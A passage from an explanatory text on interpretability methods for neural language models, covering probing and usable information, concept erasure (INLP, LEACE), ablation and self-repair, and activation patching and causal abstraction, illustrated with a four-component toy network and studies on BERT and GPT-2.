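Random networks do this well because much of the information comes directly from the words. The current word's embedding stays in the shared state even if all the layers write noise. Méloux and colleagues point out that a layer can therefore fail to beat the baseline and still carry grammatical information. Comparison with the baseline shows what training the layers added, but a component can use a content wherever it came from, as when a currency component reads the country from the embedding of "Marseille".

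### Why information alone is a weak test

Mutual information, which Harding's first criterion uses to test whether a state carries information about a property, puts no limit on how hard that information is to extract. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that processing cannot add information. If Z is the content, s the text and h = f(s) the state that the network computes from it, then

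I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; s)

The state also rarely contains less information than the text. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two texts produce exactly the same state, which is plausible because there are countably many texts and a continuum of vectors. The text could then be recovered from the state. This recovery is also processing, so the inequality also gives I(Z; s) ≤ I(Z; h), and the two quantities must be equal.

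This means that a trained network's state carries exactly as much information about the country as the text does. So does an untrained network's state, if it also differs for different texts. The first and last layers carry the same amount of information too. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. Harding's first criterion therefore rules out very little unless the probe is limited.

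Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because a weak probe gives too low an estimate. They compared BERT's states with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context, in eleven languages. BERT's estimate for grammatical tags was higher in only five languages. Its estimate for grammatical relations between words was higher in all eleven, but the largest gain was about 12%, in English. Some of the estimated gains for tags were negative, which is impossible under the theorem. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the quantities from limited data, and recommend that future work define how easy a content is to extract.

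### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a reader with limited abilities. They give the example of an encrypted message, which contains full information about the sender's plans but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. In their framework, one first chooses a family V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. H_V(Z | h) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees h, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can achieve without h. The usable information is the difference:

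I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

V-information measures how much information a set of predictors, V, can extract. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, processing can increase the usable information, as decrypting a message does for its reader.

In the four-component example, let V be the logistic probes and measure the penalty in bits. The content x has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a probe can remove all but an arbitrarily small part of it, so the usable information is 1 bit. For x · y, the best logistic probe predicts 50% for every state, so the usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose B writes its output into a fifth entry of the state, s5 = x · y. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit because a probe can read s5 directly. In this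 sense B has made x · y available, which the data processing inequality does not capture.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the reader in another way, by restricting how much data it can learn from. This helps measure how quickly a new classifier could learn to detect a content. For global availability, the form in which the state holds the content matters more, because the network's components already exist and their weights are fixed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that counts only the information a reader can use beyond some other variable. An experimenter could use it to test whether the state adds information about the country beyond what the city's name provides.

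Usable information is a better test than mutual information, but the result depends on which readers V contains. If V contains only readers with the same weights as A, B, C and D, s3 provides no usable information about x, because all four give s3 zero weight, but if V contains all linear readers, s3 provides the full bit. To choose the V that matters for global availability, an experimenter would already need to know how the network's components read the state.

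### The case for linear readers

The best reason to choose linear probes is that the components of a transformer also read the shared state largely through linear maps. Attention heads, MLP layers and the final readout all take weighted sums of the state, as a linear probe does, though usually after a normalisation. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that simple probes may show whether the information has a structure that "downstream consumers" can easily exploit.

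Linear decodability is especially relevant to global availability because it is evidence that many components could use a content with little extra computation. If the content lies along a direction, a currency component and a language component can each read it with suitable weights. If it has to be computed nonlinearly, like x · y, each component that uses it must do that computation itself, or an earlier component must do it for all of them, as B does when it writes s5.

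However, a linear probe can succeed on a content that no component reads, as with s3. It can also read signals too faint for the network to use. If an entry of the state equals 0.001 · x, a probe can give it a weight of 5,000 and be right every time, while a component with a weight of 1 would barely respond. A failed linear probe does not rule out use either, because attention heads and MLP layers also have nonlinear steps, which the probe lacks.

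Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. In *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex*, Haynes and Rees (2005) showed people tilted gratings so briefly, and masked them so well, that people could not tell which way the gratings tilted. A classifier trained on scans of the primary visual cortex could still predict the orientation better than chance. The cortex carried a content that the person could not report, as in Merikle and colleagues' experiment with masked colour words. If a decoder succeeded on both visible and invisible gratings, its success alone would not show which ones people could see.

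Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the "decoder's dictum", the principle that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. A classifier may exploit information that the brain never uses, and they do not think that restricting it to linear decoding solves the problem. They propose connecting the decoder to behaviour, for example by testing whether people respond faster when their brain activity lies further from the classifier's boundary. The analogous test in a language model would be whether a higher probe score for France goes with a higher probability of "euro". This is better than measuring accuracy alone, but s3 would also pass the test, because it rises and falls with the entries that the components do read.

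### Contents that a network does not need

The entry s3 is there by design, and trained networks may not contain anything like it. Ravichander and colleagues tested whether they do, using a task in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs and selected 69,652 in which all the main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so a network trained on them could not use it to tell the answers apart. They then probed the network's internal states for tense on new sentences, and did the same with networks trained on an equally large sample in which tense did vary.

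The results were nearly the same. For one recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions and averages its states, the probe reached 82.79% accuracy after training on past-tense pairs and 82.93% after training on mixed ones. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from the network's initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% for both kinds of training.

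Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the extra content could not help. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Although c was irrelevant to the answer, the probe could detect its presence well above chance. Training had given the network no reason to either represent or discard c. Networks with smaller internal states kept less information about c, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the explanation.

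These experiments are old for this field and did not use transformers. The probe was a classifier with 200 hidden units, so the 82% figures do not measure linear decodability, but the comparison between the two kinds of training does not depend on the type of probe. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. This holds only if the probe could have found the content in whatever form the network uses.

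### When decodability and causal role come apart

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify decodability as a claim about association. If a probe can predict from a certain layer whether a model will refuse a request, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may hold another concept that affects both the probed state and the refusal. To show that the probed state affects the refusal, an experimenter has to change that state.

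In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether small transformers use the information that a linear probe can decode from them. They trained the transformers, which had two layers of one attention head each, on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, the network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open, but not the number of open brackets, called the depth. Nevertheless, on the harder versions of the task, a linear probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67. Removing the directions that the probe used did not reduce accuracy. By contrast, when the researchers stopped the second layer's head from attending to the matching open bracket, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a random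 connection reduced it by 0.014.

However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on what the head itself reads from the state, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where it attends. So the head probably reads the directions that the probe found, even though the network can work without them. Sharma and colleagues caution that they tested only two-layer models, on tasks where the answer depends on finding a single earlier token.

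A larger model shows a similar gap between what a probe reads and what affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that uses the internal states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a state down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's output, as s3 would in the four-component example. The probe was still partly informative, since it shared some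 features with the model.

Probe accuracy also does not show where in the network a content has its effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe on the full state was 100% accurate at all 32 layers, but intervening had by far its most important effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to the single direction used in the intervention narrowed the search to the first 16 layers but did not single out layer 5.

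The final layer directly tests the argument that linear probes resemble the network's own readers, because only the final readout comes after it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to pick the correct value from about 50 candidates and picked a wrong one. A linear probe on the final-layer state recovered the correct value in 74% of these trials, against a chance rate of about 2%. The final readout is also linear, apart from the normalisation before it. The correct value was therefore in a form that a linear reader could use, but the model's own readout gave a wrong value a higher score.

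## Ablation: what fails when a content is removed

Ablation, unlike probing, changes the network. The experimenter removes a component or a content, runs the network again and records what goes wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. If a model can no longer name the currency once the country is removed from its state, some part of the model was using the country. If it still names the currency, the model may not have been using the country, or it may have had another route to the answer.

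### Removing a component or a direction

Each attention head or MLP layer adds a vector to the shared state. To ablate one of these components, the experimenter replaces its vector. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, as though the component had added nothing. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, which keeps what the component always adds and removes what depends on the text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another text, chosen at random.

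These methods remove everything the component writes, which may include many contents. To remove only the country, whichever components wrote it, an experimenter can work on the shared state. If the content lies along a unit vector v, the formula is

h' = h − v(v · h)

The formula subtracts the part of the state that lies along v. With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), v · h is 2, the part along v is (1.2, 1.6), and h' is (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to v. A component that reads the state with weights w now gets w · h − (w · v)(v · h), so its input changes in proportion to the overlap between w and v.

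In the four-component example, a probe trained on the whole state gave equal weight to s1, s2 and s3, so its direction is v = (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3. Projecting it out turns (x, x, x, y) into (0, 0, 0, y), the same result as setting the first three entries to zero.

Removing one direction from a trained network's activations often doesn't remove the content, because a second probe can still read it from other directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it used, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. This can require removing hundreds of directions.

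*LEACE* (2023), named after the method it introduces (least-squares concept erasure), replaces the loop with a single formula. The formula relies on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. The "if" direction has a short proof. The penalty is a convex function of the probe's score, so the average penalty on French stories is at least the penalty at their average score. Because the probe is linear, that average score is also its score on the average French state. The same holds for Japanese stories. If the two average states are equal, the probe therefore does no better than if it gave every story the same score, which is a constant guess.

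So the eraser only has to bring the averages together. The formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average of all states. W rescales the states so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the content, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all edits that multiply the state by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector, this one equalises the averages with the smallest mean squared change. If the states already have zero mean and need no rescaling, *MidSteer* (2026) shows that erasing along a single direction is a special case of LEACE.

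### What "no linear probe can recover it" guarantees

The guarantee covers only average losses, such as cross-entropy, over the whole set of texts that the experimenter used, so it is weaker than it seems.

In the four-component example, the average state is zero whether x and y are equal or different. The product x · y therefore already meets the guarantee, so LEACE would leave the state unchanged and component B would still compute the product. The linear rule that gets 75% of cases right would also still work, because the guarantee applies to the average penalty, not to accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that two groups can have equal averages while a linear score still tends to rank members of one above members of the other.

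The content may also remain readable in some of the texts. If B writes its output into the state as s5, that entry averages zero over all stories for both countries, so erasing the country leaves it unchanged. But in present-day stories y is +1 and s5 equals x, so a linear reader applied only to those stories recovers the country perfectly. A nonlinear component can recover it in every story by multiplying s4 by s5, since y · (x · y) = x. *LEACE* conjectures that no eraser could block every nonlinear reader without damaging the state, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

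### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes decode from it. They used INLP to remove one property at a time from the state after BERT's last layer, then measured how often the final readout still identified the right word, compared with 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the number of directions removed and the results in percent.

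| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
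| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes decoded phrase boundaries well, but removing phrase-boundary information raised the model's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to decode, and removing them lowered the model's accuracy the most. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of a property (p = 0.871).

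That result is fragile because it rests on six properties, and raw accuracy overstates how well the probe decodes names, where it is only 7 points better than guessing. The correlation with damage is about −0.09 when the properties are ranked by raw accuracy, but 0.77 when they are ranked by gain over guessing. The ranking by damage also exactly matches the ranking by number of directions removed. The table therefore does not show that decodability and damage are unrelated, though the phrase-boundary result does show that a property can be easy to decode from a state even when the next reader does not need it.

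Harding's test for use also requires the damage to match the content removed, and it did. In a version where BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing the coarse part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT now predicted words like "rotate" and "say" where it had predicted "and" and "of".

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties with more precise erasers. Word accuracy afterwards, in percent, was:

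| What they removed | Grammatical relations | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| The property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so most of the original damage is not evidence about grammar. For grammatical relations, INLP had removed 779 directions, while LEACE removed 41. BERT has only 768 dimensions, so some of INLP's directions overlapped. The properties did matter, but removing grammatical relations with LEACE caused a drop of 7 points instead of 85. Removing the coarse tags, which the probe decoded best, did the least damage with both methods.

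*LEACE* also reports that removing part-of-speech tags from one BERT layer at a time had the largest effect at layer 11 with the LEACE eraser and at layer 6 with the INLP eraser.

Erasing a property from one layer does not remove it from later layers. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were still within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the content at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to states that the earlier erasers have changed. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. An older, cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only word frequencies.

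### Contents that leave together

Even a precise erasure method can remove more than its target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes put some weight on other features even in a setup designed to make them learn only the target. Projecting out such a probe's direction also removes part of those features.

If two contents are correlated, some of this is unavoidable. Suppose that in the four-component example, x and y agree in 75% of stories, because most French stories take place in the present and most Japanese ones in the past. The entry s4 = y then averages +0.5 for France and −0.5 for Japan. A linear probe could predict the country from s4 alone, so LEACE has to change s4 as well. It replaces s4 with y − 0.5x, whose absolute value is 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. D outputs s4, so its output changes even though it never reads the country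 entries. An experimenter who counts changed outputs would wrongly list D as a consumer of the country.

The best remedy is to collect texts in which the two contents vary independently. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, instead preserves the state's covariance with the task's labels. To check for unintended damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back to the model as an explicit label and retrained the part of the model after the erasure. If only that property was missing, accuracy should recover. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy for grammatical relations rose to 97% after LEACE but only to 87% after INLP, so INLP had also removed something else. Recovery does not prove that the erasure removed only that property, because the retrained part can learn new ways to use the label.

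*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an erasure on completeness (how fully it removes the target) and selectivity (how well it preserves the rest), then takes the harmonic mean of the two. An erasure with 0.9 completeness and 0.1 selectivity scores 0.18, and one that does nothing scores 0 despite perfect selectivity.

The random-direction control can also be misleading, because removing the same number of directions may not change the state by the same amount. In a state of 768 numbers, a random direction carries on average 1/768 of the state's squared length, so 41 of them carry about 5%. The directions that separate grammatical classes may carry far more. In a fairer control, removing the random directions or other components changes the state or the output by a similar amount.

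### Redundancy

Suppose an experimenter sets s1 to zero in the four-component example. A computes sign(0) and B multiplies 0 by s4, so neither gives an answer. C computes sign(2 · 0 + s2), which is still x because s2 also carries x. The experimenter therefore counts two consumers of s1, although three components read it. Mean ablation gives the same count, since s1 averages zero when the countries are equally common. When the replacement comes from a story about the other country, resample ablation shows that C reads s1, since C then computes −2x + x = −x.

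Setting only s2 to zero breaks nothing, so this test can't distinguish s2 from s3, which no component reads. With s1 already removed, removing s2 makes C fail, but removing s3 still changes nothing. Ablation therefore reveals the route through s2 only when s1 is removed too.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that this blind spot is general. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact network. The small language model GPT-2 small provides a real example close to this. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, it continues with "Mary". Much of this prediction comes from three attention heads that copy the name to the output. Removing all three reduces the 2.57 score margin of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, because eight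 backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows once the main heads are removed. This ranking recovered the eight known backups with a score of 0.941 (chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1), against 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact network. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depth, the score fell to 0.40, so the recovery depended on which heads were removed rather than on the amount of damage.

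*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified sets of components that process whether a noun refers to something alive, removed them and searched again for backups. It found no strong, compact backup in any of four models, though it notes that a backup could be spread over many components or appear only on other data. An ablation may also do little harm because the network doesn't need what was removed. In one network from *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), zeroing what the modules received from a shared broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct.

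### Self-repair

Later components can also change their own output when an earlier one is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model directly added to the score of the model's top answer, and then resample-ablated the layer. For most layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of this direct contribution alone would, although they had expected at least as much because ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised its own contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less.

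Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct contribution

They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. It was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Possibly 30% of it came from the normalisation before the final readout, which divides the state by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number S' and grow. For a head in the last layer, whose output only the readout uses, the change in the score is

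(S/S' − 1) · score + (S/S') · (change in direct contribution)

Suppose the right word's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S' is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so 0.29 of the 0.5 appears to be repaired even though no component has responded. If S/S' is 1.04, the score rises by 0.08, as if the head had been lowering it. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises with zero ablation.

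More recent work suggests that much self-repair is ordinary behaviour that ablation makes visible. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. This pattern emerges during pretraining, and the size of the correction depends on how strongly the previous layer wrote. Ablating a layer therefore also removes the next layer's correction, which looks like compensation. If the next layer cancels a content, that content was available only to that layer.

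Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. For 68 units, the contribution followed a line, E = own + γλ, where λ is the strength of the signal and "own" is the contribution at λ = 0. The slope γ was negative for 52 of those 68, which means they opposed the signal in normal runs and opposed it less as it weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91). The study covered one task at one answer position, and only units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

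Ahmad and colleagues also tested the GPT-2 circuit. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes, so they were already active before ablation. This fits poorly with the idea that backup heads lie dormant until ablation, but it leaves three heads unexplained. Dormant and already active heads would both count towards global availability, because the definition concerns what components can do with a content. Self-repair can also change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of one of these name-copying heads grew during fine-tuning on the task.

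### Values the network never meets

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 in stories set in France and 1 in stories set in Japan. Removing the country should leave the neuron at 2, halfway between them. Mean ablation does this if the two countries are equally common, but if 90% of the stories are set in France, it sets the neuron to 2.8, which is still close to the French value. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is below even the Japanese value and which no story produces. Resample ablation sets it to 3 or 1, which either leaves the country unchanged or switches it to the other one.

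Ahmad and colleagues put all of these on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the two normal values, and Δ is the value for the opposite case minus the value for the actual one. λ is 1 in an untouched run, 0 when the signal is completely removed, and −1 when it is completely reversed. In a French story, zeroing the neuron gives λ = −2, a signal for Japan twice as strong as any Japanese story produces. In a Japanese story, it gives λ = +2, which strengthens the correct signal. An experimenter who believed that zeroing had removed the country would misread both results.

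When ablation replaces activations with values outside their normal range, the network may fail because the input is strange rather than because the content is missing. A good control keeps the replacement within the normal range and varies its strength to see whether the damage changes smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues claim their law only for λ between −1 and 1, because the response levelled off beyond full reversal.

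### One output and many consumers

Even a flawless ablation shows only that some output depends on a content. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues edited a state that fed only the final readout. In the more careful repeat with LEACE, removing the fine part-of-speech tags still lowered accuracy by 23 points, entirely through that readout. Damage can therefore be large even when a content is used very narrowly. It can also be small when use is wide. In GPT-2 small, eleven heads can help to supply "Mary", but removing the three main ones reduced the margin by only about a tenth.

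Even when several outputs are tested, ablation may not show how many components use a content. Suppose one attention head copies "France" from the word "Marseille" to the end of the prompt. Ablating that head would ruin the answers about the currency, the capital and the language, whether three components at the end of the prompt each read the country or one component looked up all three answers. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that if ablating a set of components changes the behaviour, this shows that the ablation has an effect, but not that the behaviour happens only in those components.

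To count consumers, an experimenter has to close every known route by which the content could still arrive, then record how each later component's output changes. This gives the right count in the four-component example because no component receives another's output. In a transformer, a currency component may use the country to raise the score of "euro", and a later component that never reads the country may respond to that higher score. Removing the country then changes both components' outputs, although only the currency component uses it.

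## Activation patching: what changes when a content is swapped

Activation patching takes a piece of internal state from one run, the donor, and puts it in the same place in another run, the recipient. Unlike ablation, which removes a content to see what fails, patching replaces it with another, so the experimenter can predict what the new output should be. For example, if a model uses the country in a story to answer a question about currency, a patch that changes France to Japan should change the answer from "euro" to "yen".

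Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the output of one component. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

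### How far a patch moves the output

Suppose the recipient story takes place in Osaka, the donor story takes place in Marseille, and both end by asking for the currency. A common measure of the output is the logit difference, here the score of "euro" minus the score of "yen". Say it is −2 in the recipient run, +3 in the donor run and +1.5 after patching. The normalised effect is

(patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient) = (1.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.7

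The patch moved the output 70% of the way from the recipient to the donor, a normalised effect of 0.7. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the output matches the donor's. Another common measure counts only whether the answer switched. It did here, as the odds shifted from 7.4:1 in favour of "yen" to 4.5:1 in favour of "euro". A patched logit difference of +0.1 would also count as a switch, although its normalised effect would be only 0.42.

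*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that replacing the state at every position of one layer has an effect of exactly 1, whatever the network does inside, when the two prompts have the same length. All later components then receive what they received in the donor run, so the patch cannot show where the content was. Smaller patches are more informative. In one of the paper's examples, a small model read two film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

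The effect of a partial patch can also exceed 1. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched both words in another small model, Pythia-410m, they measured effects of 1.20 at layer 14 and 1.22 at layer 15. The patched run mixes two reviews, and its output need not lie between the outputs for those reviews.

### Restoring and corrupting

Many experiments compare a clean prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes the restoring direction, in which the model runs on the corrupted prompt but with the activations of chosen components copied from the clean run. If the behaviour returns, those activations were enough to produce it in that setting. The corrupting direction copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, which is resample ablation with a donor that the experimenter has chosen. If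 the behaviour disappears, it depended on the original activations.

Restoring an entry and corrupting it can give different results. Suppose a component raises the score of "euro" if either of two entries in the shared state signals France. Restoring one entry brings "euro" back, but corrupting one does no harm because the other is intact. If the component needs both entries to signal France, restoring one does nothing, but corrupting one breaks the answer. Using only one of these methods can therefore miss entries that the component reads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining restoration with ablation and checking that the effect holds on new examples.

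### Patching the four-component example

In the four-component example, the state is (x, x, x, y), and the donor is a story about the other country. The table shows each component's output after different changes to the state.

| Change to the state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | x · y | x | y |
| s1 becomes −x | −x | −x · y | −x | y |
| s2 becomes −x | x | x · y | x | y |
| s3 becomes −x | x | x · y | x | y |
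| s1 becomes 0 | no answer | no answer | x | y |
| s1 becomes 0 and s2 becomes −x | no answer | no answer | −x | y |

Ablating s1 did not reveal that C uses it, but patching s1 flips the outputs of all three of its consumers. C now computes 2 · (−x) + x = −x, because it gives the false value in s1 twice the weight of the true value in s2.

Patching s2 alone changes nothing, since C computes 2x − x = x. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was encoded elsewhere. That inference would be wrong here, because s2 carries the country and C reads it. Once s1 is zero, patching s2 flips C, but patching s3 still has no effect.

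Patching is most informative when the donor and recipient stories differ only in the content of interest. Suppose the recipient story is set in present-day France and the donor story in Japan in the past. Patching the whole state changes both x and y, so B's output, x · y, stays the same even though B uses both contents. If the donor story differs only in its country, B's output flips.

### Patching one direction

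To patch a content that lies along a unit vector v, the experimenter replaces only that part of the recipient's state:

h' = h_recipient + (v · h_donor − v · h_recipient) v

Ablation by projection sets a state's component along v to zero. This formula sets it to the donor's component and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), a recipient state of (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v, and a donor state of (−3, 1) has a component of −1. The patched state is (2, 1) + (−1 − 2) · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4), which also has a component of −1 along v.

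The direction may come from a probe, from the difference between the average states of two classes, or from a readout such as the Jacobian lens. Makelov and colleagues derived one from a known consumer, the attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output when GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They computed the direction in the shared state that most shifts these heads' attention from one name to the other. Patching along it made the model answer "John" in 45.1% of cases, compared with 54.8% when they patched the whole state at that point.

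### Patching one connection

An ordinary patch changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes what one consumer receives from one sender. This is easy to do because the shared state is a sum of what earlier components wrote:

consumer's input = h_recipient − sender's output in the recipient run + sender's output in the donor run

All other components still receive the recipient's state. If the consumer's output changes, it read something that the sender wrote.

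Path patching can show whether a component reads the country directly, which ablation could not settle. Suppose a later component responds only to the higher score of "euro" and never reads the country. Patching the direct path from the component that wrote the country changes the currency component's output but not the later component's, so only the currency component is a direct consumer.

Testing every connection takes a lot of computation. A model with 40 layers of 30 attention heads has 702,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair may need testing on many prompts. Redundancy makes this harder, because a consumer that receives the content from two senders may not respond when only one of them changes.

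### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the steps a network uses to solve a task. Researchers write the hypothesis as a simple algorithm with named variables. For the currency question, the algorithm might first map the city to its country, then map the country to its currency. The researchers propose that a certain part of the network's state holds the variable "country". They swap that variable between two runs of the algorithm, swap the corresponding part between two runs of the network, and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. In causal abstraction, the framework for comparing such algorithms with networks, these patches are called interchange interventions.

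Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that at 100% the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. A different set of donors might still expose a mismatch. The test is especially demanding when the swap should produce an answer that neither run gave.

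The proposed algorithm for the sentence about Mary and John checks whether the repeated name, John, appeared first or second, then returns the other name. If the patch swaps this position, the model should answer "John". The task is a good test because both runs originally answer "Mary", so a patch cannot succeed by copying the donor's answer.

### Learning the direction

The experimenter often does not know which direction holds a variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Wu, Geiger and co-authors developed, learns the direction by gradient descent. It starts with a random direction, patches along it for many pairs of prompts, and adjusts it to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability that the patched network gives to the algorithm's answer. The network's weights stay fixed.

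DAS can also learn several directions at once. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the general patch as

h' = A⁻¹((I − D) A(h_recipient) + D A(h_donor))

where A rewrites the state in new coordinates, D selects the coordinates that hold the variable, I keeps all coordinates, and A⁻¹ converts the result back. If A is a rotation and D selects one coordinate, this is the same as patching along one direction.

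In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a single direction in the shared state after layer 8 (counting from 0) that switched the answer to "John" about 70% of the time. They then looked for the same variable in the outputs of that layer's attention heads. Each head alone gave 0% accuracy, the two most important heads together gave less than 20%, and the whole attention layer gave about 48%. An experimenter who patched one head at a time would have concluded that none of them wrote the position variable.

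### When a part does more than the whole

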